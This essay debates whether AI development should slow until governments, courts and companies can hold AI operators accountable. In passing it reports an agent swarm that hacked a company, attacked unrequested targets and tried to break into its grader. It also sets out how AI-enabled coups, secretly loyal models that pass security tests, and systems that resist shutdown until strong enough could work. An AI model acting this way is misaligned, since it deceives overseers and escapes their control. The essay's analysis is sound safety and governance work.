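# Should the pace of AI development depend on the quality of the institutions deploying it?

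## What would it mean for the pace of AI to depend on institutions?

The pace of AI development is how quickly companies and governments build more capable AI systems. For years, even people who feared advanced AI treated that pace as fixed. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that they had dismissed the option of slowing it and had worked on making the machines safe instead. By the second half of 2026, intentionally slowing AI development had become known as "pacing" (Noahpinion, *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*), and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*).

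Most of the debate over the pace of AI is about technical safety, meaning methods for making AI systems behave as intended and for testing whether they do. A separate question is whether AI should advance more slowly while the companies, governments and regulators that will control the systems once they work are incompetent or unaccountable, and faster once those institutions improve. A conditional pace is a rule under which the permitted speed of AI development rises or falls with the quality of institutions.

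Police facial recognition shows the problem on a small scale. In central London, a system that compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for his brother. Officers stopped him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints, according to the law firm CMS in *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police’s live facial recognition policy*. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who directs the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy in court, arguing that the police faced no meaningful constraints. Two judges ruled against them that April in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), finding enough constraints to prevent abuse, as Computer Weekly reported in *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*.

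Moscow had live facial recognition on more than 3,000 cameras by September 2017 and in its underground from the following spring, according to the European Court of Human Rights. The authorities used it to identify, find and arrest a man named Glukhin after he travelled on the underground with a life-size cardboard figure as a one-man protest. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court held that police use of facial recognition needs detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, and it found violations of his rights to private life and free expression. But Russia had stopped being subject to the court on 16 September 2022, nearly ten months before the ruling, as Biometric Update noted in *ECJ [sic] hits Russia with human rights violations due to facial recognition use*.

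There is no evidence that the two cities bought the same product. In these two incidents, the Moscow system worked better technically. It found the man its operators wanted, while the London system mistook one man for his brother. The difference that matters here is the legal recourse each man had afterwards. Thompson could make the police defend their policy before judges whose orders bind them, whereas Glukhin won his case against a state that had already withdrawn from the court.

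Suppose both forces run the same system with the same error rates, and its developer is a year from finishing a far stronger version that can follow every resident of a city at once. Many people would say that the two forces should not receive it on the same day, and that refusing to sell it to the unaccountable force would be enough. The case is harder if that force can buy a copy elsewhere or steal one. Then the only way to keep the stronger version from it for longer is to delay building it, which also delays it for London.

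### Building AI and putting it to use

Capability development means building AI systems that can do more. Deployment means putting one to use, inside a company or government or among the public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, slowed both in the autumn of 2026. It delayed development by postponing its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model (a model at the leading edge of capability) and paused the general release of new ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The release pause lasts until the company's misuse classifiers, programs that catch harmful uses, improve (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

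The line between development and deployment blurs when companies use AI to build AI. A model that writes code and runs experiments inside its maker's laboratory is deployed, but it also speeds up development. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help build its successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times interpreted the gap as a sign of investor pressure. A law that covers only public release would not affect this loop, nor would a regulator that first sees a model on the day it goes on sale.

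AI is already speeding up its own development. In mid-2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models wrote most of the software at the leading AI companies, though four years earlier they could hardly write one sensible line of code. That September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had accelerated drastically since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was doing more to build the next generation. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, and Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Models cannot yet build their successors without human help, though Amodei thinks they could "in the near future". Developers' control of AI has not kept up. Amodei's other reason for wanting a slower pace was an incident in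 which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the startup Hugging Face, attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that graded their work.

Several parties set the speed of development. Companies decide when to train and how many people to assign; Anthropic is moving more than 100 staff into alignment, security and safeguards, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. A company can slow down alone without falling behind only while its lead lasts. Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk who works at Anthropic and speaks for himself, calls this "burning a lead". Leads are short; Constantin quotes Amodei saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Investors, at least in principle, push companies not to slow down. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November and they dipped below the offer price within days,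 yet the stock was up about 8% on the morning Amodei announced the delay, so investors do not react badly to every pause.

Chip suppliers matter because frontier AI needs enormous amounts of computing power from what Carlsmith calls "a very specific supply chain", so anyone who can restrict that chain has leverage. Governments can use that leverage through export controls, or they can regulate AI companies directly. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asks for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a company with employee-like access). The legislation would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier as a whole.

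More institutions have a say in deployment than in development. A police force or a ministry decides whether to use a system, and a court may order it to stop using the system. A country with no frontier AI company of its own may therefore have considerable say over deployment, even though it has little over development.

People disagree about whether the companies should be choosing the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. Karpf wants Amodei to be entrusted with less power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field to spread good practice draws other companies into racing as well. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

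### Competence, accountability and rules

Institutional quality is the degree to which an institution is competent, accountable and bound by rules. An institution is competent if it can do what it sets out to do. To govern AI, it needs governance capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, money, information and legal power to make and enforce decisions. It is accountable if others, such as courts, legislatures, voters or boards, can check, punish or remove those who hold power in it. It is bound by rules if it acts within limits that are fixed in advance and that its leaders cannot set aside when inconvenient.

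In practice, institutions can have some of these properties and lack others. The Moscow authorities were competent enough to find one man in a city of millions, and no court at home or abroad stopped them. Elsewhere, rules exist but institutions lack the competence to carry them out. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), a comparison of countries, found evidence that active frameworks for governing AI were being implemented in only 55% of cases, and in 45% in the Global South.

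An institution can have some of the capacities it needs to govern AI and lack others. Britain's AI Security Institute exists to test advanced models, but White reported that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to it, which suggests that the institute had the means to test the model but could not compel Anthropic to provide it. According to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), the AI governance institutions that governments have founded since 2024 have no mandate to monitor systems already in use, so they apply their expertise to the risks of future models rather than to present harms.

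An institution's competence also depends partly on whether it can keep pace with the technology it governs. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses the term "governance latency" for the delay between when a problem appears and when institutions can respond effectively. A regulator that needs three years to write a rule may be adequate for a technology that changes every ten years but useless for one that changes every six months.

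A single score for institutional quality would hide important differences between institutions. An honest regulator with too few engineers and an expert security service that answers to no one might get the same score, yet they call for different treatment. The regulator will make mistakes that others can see and correct, and more money and time would help it. More time might make the security service more capable without making it more accountable.

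The institutions in question include AI companies, national governments, regulators and international bodies. AI companies build the systems and are the first to use them. Even a system's technical safety depends on whether its developers are, in Amodei's words, "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". National governments, including their police and armed forces, buy AI and are the only institutions that can lawfully use force with it. Regulators are supposed to check both companies and governments, often with fewer specialists than either. International bodies have the broadest scope but the least power to enforce their decisions. Carlsmith observes that no entity does between states what a national government does between companies, and he doubts that anyone should want one, given how much power it would hold.

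### Four forms of conditional pace

A rule could tie the pace of AI to institutions in several ways. In what follows, *v* is the speed at which developers are allowed to increase AI capabilities, and *q* is some measure of the quality of the relevant institutions.

Under a threshold, *v* is zero until *q* reaches a fixed level, and then development goes ahead. Carlsmith suggests a technical threshold, in which the law would forbid a company to proceed "unless a neutral third party certifies that clear safety standards are met". He expects companies to face such a check at each new level of capability and to have a workable way of passing it, and he thinks it is misleading to picture one long pause. An institutional threshold would also require, for example, that a regulator can compel a company to hand over a model for testing.

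On a sliding scale, *v* rises with *q*, so better institutions can move faster and no single threshold separates stopping from proceeding. How steeply *v* should rise depends on the benefits and harms of each year of delay, which researchers try to calculate with formal models of timing. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* sketches a version for a single company, which works out how fast it could safely advance its AI with its current processes and commits to going no faster. The company is excused from this commitment if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The requirement that the difference be demonstrable matters a lot, because most companies in a race think they are more careful than their rivals.

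Another approach is to specify which protective measures must be in place before each step in AI development, which avoids having to score institutions. Under Anthropic's pause on general releases, for example, better misuse classifiers come before the release. Outsiders can check whether a listed measure exists more easily than they can grade an institution, but somebody has to know in advance which measures will matter.

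A restriction on recipients limits who may have the system without changing *v*. American export controls on chips are a large-scale example, and Amodei wants to keep them while seeking agreement with China on safety. In the case of the two police forces, London would get the stronger system and Moscow would not. This form of dependence places the least burden on everyone else, but it fails once the excluded body can build, buy or steal an equivalent. If that is likely, we have to consider development and the other forms again.

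### The main positions

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites surveys in which AI researchers disagree widely about the best pace and a significant fraction favour slower progress. Some writers hold more than one of the main positions.

On one view, AI should not advance faster than the ability of courts, legislatures and boards to check whoever controls it, because even a perfectly obedient system could serve an AI-enabled coup, in which a few people seize power illegitimately by using advanced AI in place of human supporters. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) worries that an obedient superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) could do great damage at the bidding of someone like Vladimir Putin. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) finds it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are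 mature enough to wield such power.

Others hold that the pace should depend only on technical safety. Developers would wait until they can show that the next systems will behave as intended, and then go ahead regardless of who will use them. Carlsmith comes close to this view. He values capability restraint (deliberately slowing, pausing or steering the growth of AI capabilities) mainly because it gives safety research more time, though he also fears that enforcing it internationally would concentrate power.

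Advocates of differential technology development want to develop risk-reducing technologies before the risky ones they protect against, and worry less about the overall speed. *From AGI to ASI* is compatible with this approach because it treats governance as a way to steer AI as well as slow it down.

Finally, some oppose slowing down because they think only careful developers would do so, leaving the most powerful systems with worse companies or governments. Amodei wants a slower pace but rejects a pause partly for this reason. White reported that China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September appeal by accusing American organisations of fearmongering.

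## If AI systems obey their operators, does it matter who the operators are?

Those who want courts, legislatures and boards to keep up with AI worry about what happens if safety research succeeds. Much of that research aims at intent alignment, the property of an AI system that reliably tries to do what its operator wants, whatever that is. A camera network with that property would serve the police in Moscow as faithfully as the police in London. From there, the argument for a conditional pace has four steps:

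1. An intent-aligned system puts its abilities at the disposal of whoever operates it.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI can do the work of the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation rulers have always needed.
3. What happens next therefore depends on what the operators want and on who can still stop them.
4. The people who could stop them are not ready, and slower development would give them time to get ready.

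*Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post that maps research directions, makes most of this argument in a few lines: AI does what its operators want, they no longer need other people, and power concentrates in their hands. Only the step about time concerns the pace of AI development, and it needs its own defence.

An aligned system serves its operator by definition, but it is less obvious who the operator is. Someone typing into a chatbot gives it instructions, but the company has trained it to refuse some of them. The operators who matter most are the people who can change that training or use a copy without the refusals. Power is also relative, so if a thousand rival organisations had equally capable systems, none would gain much on the others. The argument therefore depends on unequal access as well as obedience.

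### Why refusal has been a check

Rulers need people to fight, administer and work for them, and those people can refuse. Whether soldiers resist a coup depends on more than their consciences. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups by what each soldier expects the others to do. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and don't want to be on the losing side, so they back whoever seems to be winning. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that the generals already support them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, soldiers act on it and it becomes true. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can win this way even when most of the rest prefer the old government, because those who prefer it can't safely find out how many others agree.

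In an established democracy, the same expectations protect the government. Soldiers are loyal to the constitution and assume that their colleagues are too, so an officer who plans a coup expects to be arrested. Civilian discontent can matter too, as in Davidson's example of a military government in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic regime because so much of society was dissatisfied with military rule.

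Officials are a check on executive coups, a slower kind of takeover in which an elected leader packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removes constraints one by one. Civil servants can delay, refuse orders or talk to the press. The leader also has to offer supporters a justification they can accept, which rules out some of the most brazen moves.

Relying on people to refuse orders often fails as a check on power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and Venezuela went from a healthy democracy to an authoritarian state even though its soldiers and officials were human. Coups are most common in countries that mix democracy and autocracy. Countries where people can still be relied on to refuse therefore have the most to lose from automation.

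An automated army obeys whomever its designers program it to obey. Davidson says that under current American law it might be legal to program military robots to follow the president's instructions. A plotter would not need to control all of them. If 10% obeyed the plotter and the other 90% had been designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis, the coup would succeed, so a default of inaction that seems cautious would help the plotter.

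### How a small group could take power

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how such a takeover could happen. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

The most open way to use AI for a coup is to staff an institution with systems that put one leader's instructions above everything else. The process starts with ordinary automation, because rivals are automating or machines are cheaper. Someone then has to decide what the systems should do when the leader's orders conflict with the law. In one hypothetical case, an army under pressure from a foreign rival trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. In another, a popular president demands government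 systems with minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the media protest, but the courts let the project go ahead. Neither case requires anyone to have planned a coup at the start.

Obedient software could help a leader even without robots. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would let them use these powers selectively against opponents. An electoral commission run by obedient AI systems would have nobody likely to refuse an order or leak it.

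A leader can also hide whom the systems obey. Suppose a chief executive has replaced the company's engineers with AI that follows instructions, and orders it to build models that are secretly loyal to the chief executive. Those models build the same loyalty into their successors. Some generations later, the company's models design military robots that pass every security test but will act on the chief executive's order. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", demonstration models that conceal their goals until they can act on them. When an army inspects the robots before buying them, the tampering may have happened years earlier inside the company. If that company is far ahead of everyone else, there may be nobody outside it with the skill to find the tampering.

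Even if the army and civil service used no AI, a few people could gain a decisive advantage by keeping the best systems for themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for the average American worker. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person would do a month's thinking in a day. Such a workforce could break into an army's autonomous weapons, design and manufacture drones in secret, or find legal weaknesses in a constitution. As of April 2025, companies did not have to disclose publicly what the models they used internally could do.

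These methods reinforce one another, since an AI workforce that openly obeys a chief executive is the obvious tool for building hidden loyalties into the next generation of AI systems. They also don't require alignment to be solved. Someone could seize power using systems that only appear obedient, and hold it until the systems took it for themselves.

The evidence is uneven. Coups are well documented and sleeper agents exist, but the scenarios are hypothetical, and the worst ones assume that one developer gets far ahead. The authors think the danger is considerably smaller, but still serious, with several evenly matched companies.

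### The safeguards and their limits

The authors want companies' model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave, to include rules against helping with coups. They want similar rules in contracts with governments. They also say that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should buy from several suppliers whose systems were designed with different companies' AI. More tentatively, they suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens and should have a remote off-switch that does not rely on the AI's judgement.

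Under proposals for enforcing these rules, independent auditors would search models for hidden loyalties, with access to the training data and ideally the training code and its history of changes. Different teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. Companies would record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store it in several places, so that later tampering would show. Security would have to hold even against the company's senior executives, because they are the most likely culprits.

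The third part of the plan is to vary access according to how dangerous each capability is. Strategic advice should be widely available, because it does most harm when only one side has it. Hacking tools should go first to those who defend critical systems. Military capabilities should stay restricted, but several government bodies should oversee them. Legislators from all the major parties should receive information about what the models can do.

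A determined leader could remove many of these protections. The authors reply that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own, and that many would-be usurpers would act only if they had an easy opportunity. Both points are reasonable, but they apply best where contracts still bind the government. The authors also admit that some dangerous acts, such as building a hidden loyalty into an AI system, may not be illegal, and that many of a plotter's requests would look like ordinary lobbying or security work.

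Slower development is not among their main recommendations, but they want the safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. If AI gains that ability first, developers must either wait or go ahead without the safeguards. For developers who wait, the pace of development depends on how soon the safeguards are ready.

### How likely is it?

The most recent figures come from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a LessWrong post. It gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that the alignment problem is solved.

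Most of that risk involves heads of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy gains the lead in AI over the democracies. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes through company leaders add up to only about 8%, roughly a third of the total, mainly because a company's home government would probably notice it growing stronger and could step in. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives the same reason for considering a private company the least likely candidate for world domination. A government's own AI project has no higher authority above it at home, though other countries could still restrain it by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips.

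The figures are mostly judgement. nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates, though more fine-grained. Breaking a question into parts can expose inconsistencies, but it adds no observations, and there are no past cases of superintelligence to check the answer against. The author describes the ranges as wide.

The 23% is conditional on both assumptions holding, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance of that would put the overall probability of this outcome at 11.5%. The cut-off also excludes a ruling elite of 200 unaccountable people, although most people living under such an elite would notice little difference.

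Hadshar notes in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* that researchers disagree about whether company heads or heads of state are the greater threat, and about whether to expect a deliberate seizure of power or a drift towards concentrated power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines the drift.

The split of risk between governments and companies is more useful than the total for setting a pace that depends on institutional quality. If nonplus is even roughly right, a rule that waited only for better-governed AI companies would leave most of the risk in place. Transferring frontier AI to a single government project could increase the risk, and Davidson and his co-authors advise against this unless other dangers make it necessary. The largest routes to that risk also have conflicting remedies, because delay by the democracies alone could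 help an autocracy overtake them.

### The case for a pause even if alignment works

Michael Dickens, who blogs about AI risk, thinks the danger justifies stopping AI development. In *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (April 2026), he imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and that the head of the programme decides to take over. The president sends the army to capture the data centres, and the superintelligence defeats it. Congress orders the agency to hand over control, and the agency refuses. Individual rights would then survive only if whoever controlled the system chose to respect them.

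Dickens concludes that it hardly matters whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds superintelligence first. This supports a pause but is hard to reconcile with allowing faster development as institutions improve. If superintelligence defeats every outside check, even excellent courts would do little to protect a country, and speeding up development because courts had improved would be a mistake. Institutions would help only if they controlled the system before it became that strong, or influenced how its makers trained it.

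One commenter on the essay objected that DARPA's staff would probably hand the system over to the government, and that officials would notice its progress and intervene beforehand. The commenter added that the United States had the atomic bomb and Oppenheimer did not take over. The bomb is a poor comparison because it could not replace the people needed to build it, deliver it or run a country afterwards. The point about early intervention is stronger, and it is consistent with the low figure that nonplus gives for company leaders. But the same problem would then apply to the government that intervened.

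Dickens argues in *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* that humanity can't build an obedient superintelligence first and leave every other problem to it. In Dickens's account, the system would either have fixed values or be corrigible, meaning that it does what its controllers say and lets them change its goals. Fixed values would make any moral mistake permanent. Corrigibility would leave time for reflection, but the first person to gain access could use the system to seize power, so somebody has to solve the problem of concentrated power before superintelligence exists.

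He lists several other problems that alignment would leave unsolved, including misuse, mass unemployment and the treatment of animals and AI systems. Leaving even one unsolved could be catastrophic, and a global moratorium would allow time to work on all of them at once. He concedes that a moratorium would be hard to achieve and that he is not confident that campaigning for one is the best use of effort. He complains that other researchers seldom discuss the option, even to reject it.

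A commenter replied that once people know how to align AI, the remaining problem is an ordinary, though very high-stakes, political struggle over whose values go into the system. Dickens largely accepted this description but saw "basically zero chance" that good people would win, because the people who fight hardest for absolute power tend to be those who should not have it. If he is right, choosing admirable operators is a weak strategy, and accountability matters much more than character. Competence without accountability could increase the danger, because a competent usurper is more likely to succeed. He assumes that people would use a pause to build the missing checks.

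The philosopher Simon Friederich made a similar diagnosis in 2023 but proposed a different remedy. He wrote about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defined as AI superior to humans in almost every respect, in effect superintelligence. He argued that the risk from misaligned systems is mostly transitional and falls close to zero once developers know how to build aligned ones and do so, whereas obedient systems are dangerous for as long as they exist, because good operators may be corrupted or replaced. Even a small annual risk adds up. If, for illustration, the chance of catastrophic abuse were 1% a year, the chance of at least one such abuse in a century would be about 63%.

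Friederich considered letting only elected leaders use such systems, under strict rules. He objected that the AI would not resist a leader who broke the rules, and that other people might be too weak to do so. He suggested that liberal democracies develop AGI over generations as something like a constitutional court or a university system, with its own norms and the ability to resist capture by any individual, rather than aim for intent alignment. But a system able to defy a tyrant could also defy everyone else, and its preferences might be disastrous for people.

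He did not conclude that development should stop. A ban would be hard to define and intrusive to enforce, and it would not bind developers in other countries. The strategy he outlined even has democracies building AGI faster than other states if they can, although he called this very dangerous if misalignment is the larger risk. Friederich and Dickens agree about the danger of obedient systems but recommend different speeds of development.

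### Checks without delay

A narrower form of disobedience might be enough. O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 1* defined a law-following AI as a system designed to comply rigorously with a set of human laws, interpreted by legal methods, as if they applied to it as they do to a person. It would comply whether or not the person instructing it wanted it to. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) later developed the idea for AI agents that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts. Such a system would refuse an illegal order, as a soldier can. Operators could then use its abilities only for lawful purposes, so the first step of the argument would fail.

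Law has practical advantages over a new moral code, because legislatures have already written it and courts exist to settle what it means. One obstacle is that machines are not legal persons and so have no legal duties to obey. O'Keefe and his co-authors would give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this their central innovation and looks to Spanish law for an existing parallel.

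Law-following AI protects people only as well as the law does, though. Executive coups proceed largely through legal changes, and a leader who controls the legislature can make the next step lawful before ordering it. A law-following camera network in Moscow would presumably have applied the rules under which the police arrested Glukhin. It is also hard to judge what is lawful in a crisis, because both sides usually claim that the law supports them. The quality of courts and legislatures therefore still matters, because they decide which orders these systems will refuse.

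Law-following AI may not avoid delay either. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) call for governments to verify that agents obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them public power. If nobody can yet perform that test, deployment faces a long wait. Hidden loyalties make the test harder, because a system built to deceive would follow the law until breaking it served its hidden loyalty. O'Keefe and colleagues call their proposal a first step that leaves many important questions unanswered.

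Giving many parties access to powerful AI would provide a different kind of check, since rivals could resist anyone who tried to take over. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) sketches how this might work. Everyone receives a capable AI assistant that falls short of superintelligence. Developers then make an improvement too small for the new system to defeat all the old ones combined, and give everyone that version before making the next. A developer that kept the new version to itself could not use it to overpower everyone else.

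Dickens gives the plan a 1–10% chance of working. It fails if attack is easier than defence, because one malicious owner could then do catastrophic damage. Many powerful systems with different goals might also threaten or fight one another. The plan also requires slow progress, so somebody has to keep each improvement small. Dickens thinks this would take a binding international agreement, monitoring of AI chips and a way to shut down the data centres of anyone who broke the rules, which is most of what a pause would need. Forethought's version requires less, since auditors, legislators and several competing companies can watch one another without every citizen owning a frontier model. It works best while those companies have similar capabilities, and Davidson and his co-authors expect that balance to become harder to maintain once AI does most of the research.

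## Why do some hold that technical safety alone should set the pace?

The quality of an AI system's operators matters most if they can control it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades, think nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. If they are right, it makes no difference whether the builder is honest or accountable, and everyone should stop trying to build one until scientists know how to make it safe.

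Others leave institutions out of the decision because they are much more hopeful. They expect developers to solve alignment, and they think aligned AI can then help repair courts, regulators and legislatures faster than people could alone. They would wait for technical safety but consider any further delay a waste.

### If nobody can control it

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues for a halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI also argued for one that year in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

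The argument is that a system able to complete long projects in an unpredictable world has to keep working towards its goal whatever gets in the way, much as the chess program Stockfish keeps playing to win however its opponent responds. The obstacles include people who try to switch the system off or change its goal. This would matter less if developers could give it the right goal, but they train modern AI rather than design it. Training adjusts a neural network until its behaviour scores well, and many different goals can produce the same good scores. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste helped people eat well until they invented junk food.

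Testing a system that has no chance of taking over doesn't settle whether it would be safe once it could. A system with the wrong goals would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but the first failure of a superintelligence might kill everyone.

None of these steps depends on who builds superintelligence, so MIRI expects the same result from a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship. Its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, lasting at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can build it without destroying themselves. As a first step, governments would track AI hardware, confine advanced work to a few monitored sites and agree on who can order a shutdown.

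Someone with MIRI's beliefs would pay little attention to institutions because improving them would reduce the total risk only slightly. Let *p* be the chance that the builders lose control, and *h* the chance that operators who keep control use it catastrophically. The total risk is *p* + (1 − *p*)*h*. Suppose better institutions would cut *h* from 40% to 10%. If *p* is 90%, the total falls only from 94% to 91%. If *p* is 10%, it falls from 46% to 19%. These inputs are invented, but whatever the numbers, a given cut in *h* reduces the total risk more when *p* is lower. Progress in technical safety therefore weakens the case for ignoring institutions.

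Most critics, including some who also fear an AI takeover, dispute MIRI's high estimate of *p*. They think developers may have a few years with AI that is about as capable as human researchers but not yet able to overpower everyone. During that time, AI could do much of the safety research, and people could test their methods on systems whose failures they would survive. Defenders of MIRI's view answer that the methods must still work the first time on a system that *could* take over, however slowly it arrives. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the methods would probably fail. Methods often carry over to new conditions, and whether these would depends on what changes between the last safe system and the first dangerous one. Nobody has observed that change, so a figure above 90% rests on judgement.

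### If aligned AI could repair institutions

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a common view among people who expect superintelligence is that humanity will either fail to align AI and permanently lose control, or succeed and then use AI to solve all its other problems. The paper rejects this hopeful view.

One argument for letting technical safety alone set the pace is that many institutions perform badly because they lack things AI could provide cheaply. A regulator with twelve engineers could have the equivalent of thousands, enough to read every record a company hands over. Courts could clear their backlogs. Governments could verify compliance with treaties they now refuse to sign because they can't detect cheating. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that advanced AI could bring "unprecedented levels of coordination, cooperation, and competent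 governance".

Institutional reform is slow without AI's help. Suppose a country would need 20 years to build a competent regulator by ordinary means, but only two with aligned AI. If developers waited ten years for the regulator, it would be only half built, and people would have gone without ten years of new medicines. If developers went ahead at once, the country would have its regulator in two years. Waiting for better institutions would therefore leave those institutions worse off. The same argument doesn't apply to waiting for alignment, because nobody could rely on misaligned AI to reform institutions.

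The example assumes that the people in charge want a better regulator. A ruler who benefits from weak courts could use the same AI to keep them weak, and Dickens's objection about the first person to gain access to an obedient superintelligence applies here too. Aligned AI fixes a lack of competence much more easily than a lack of accountability, since the people who would have to order accountability reforms are often the ones those reforms would restrain.

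In the example, AI also either exists or doesn't, with no levels in between. If systems well short of superintelligence can already audit companies and draft laws, developers could pause at that level and institutions would still have the systems' help. To show that the pause was wasteful, its opponents would have to argue that only much stronger AI could repair the institutions.

### Which problems can wait for superintelligence?

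MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI capable of doing research will bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. During those years, people would face what the two authors call grand challenges, developments that force important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. If a century of change took ten years, a law that needed three years to pass would take effect after 30 years' worth of change.

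They ask which of these challenges people can leave to an aligned superintelligence. Some challenges arise before its help is available. For others, its advice would come too late to act on. They also consider how present choices could affect whether, when and how people use superintelligent assistance, since advice is no use if nobody asks for it.

The search for cures passes this test easily. A superintelligence would probably do it better than human scientists, and failing to find a cure this year doesn't stop anyone from finding it later. The challenges that MacAskill and Moorhouse list are harder to defer:

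- **Human takeover.** The danger of an AI-enabled coup arrives no later than the system that people were counting on to prevent it, so this problem can't wait.
- **Destructive technologies.** The list includes bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology. AI well short of superintelligence might help someone make a bioweapon or a drone swarm, so waiting for superintelligence before building defences would be risky. Dangerous nanotechnology may be further away, which leaves more room for AI to help.
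- **Digital beings and resources in space.** Whether an AI system can have interests of its own is the sort of question on which superintelligent advice could be valuable. But if companies had already built whole industries on digital workers without rights, they would have strong reasons to ignore the answer. States, similarly, might find it easier to agree to share resources in space before any of them knows who will get there first.
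- **Collective epistemology.** This is a society's shared ability to work out what is true. AI could improve it or distort it. If distortion came first, people might no longer be able to tell good advice from bad by the time good advice was available.

The claim that everything else can wait for aligned AI is too strong, because it holds only for problems that will still be solvable by then, and several of the most serious ones may not be.

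The implications for the pace of AI are less clear. Most of these deadlines depend on what AI can do rather than the date, so slower development would postpone them and leave more years to prepare. That supports making the pace depend on the quality of institutions, provided people use the extra years. But MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly urge people to start preparing now, and someone could fully accept that advice and still oppose any slowdown.

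### Nielsen's objection

A different criticism is that alignment, even if it works, leaves the main danger in place. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that this danger comes from the power superintelligence confers, whether people or machines use it. He worries about what he calls recipes for ruin, which are cheap, easily made technologies that could kill most or all of humanity. Nobody knows of one today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that such technologies can be discovered. Superintelligence could find in years what might otherwise take centuries.

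An aligned system might refuse to help with a weapon, but Nielsen expects that other systems would not. Armies and some open-source developers want AI without such limits. Removing these limits is also cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an openly available model to give far more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. Nielsen thinks this reflects a lasting asymmetry. Every developer can agree on the clear target of understanding the world, but restrictions have to be added afterwards, and people disagree about where to put them.

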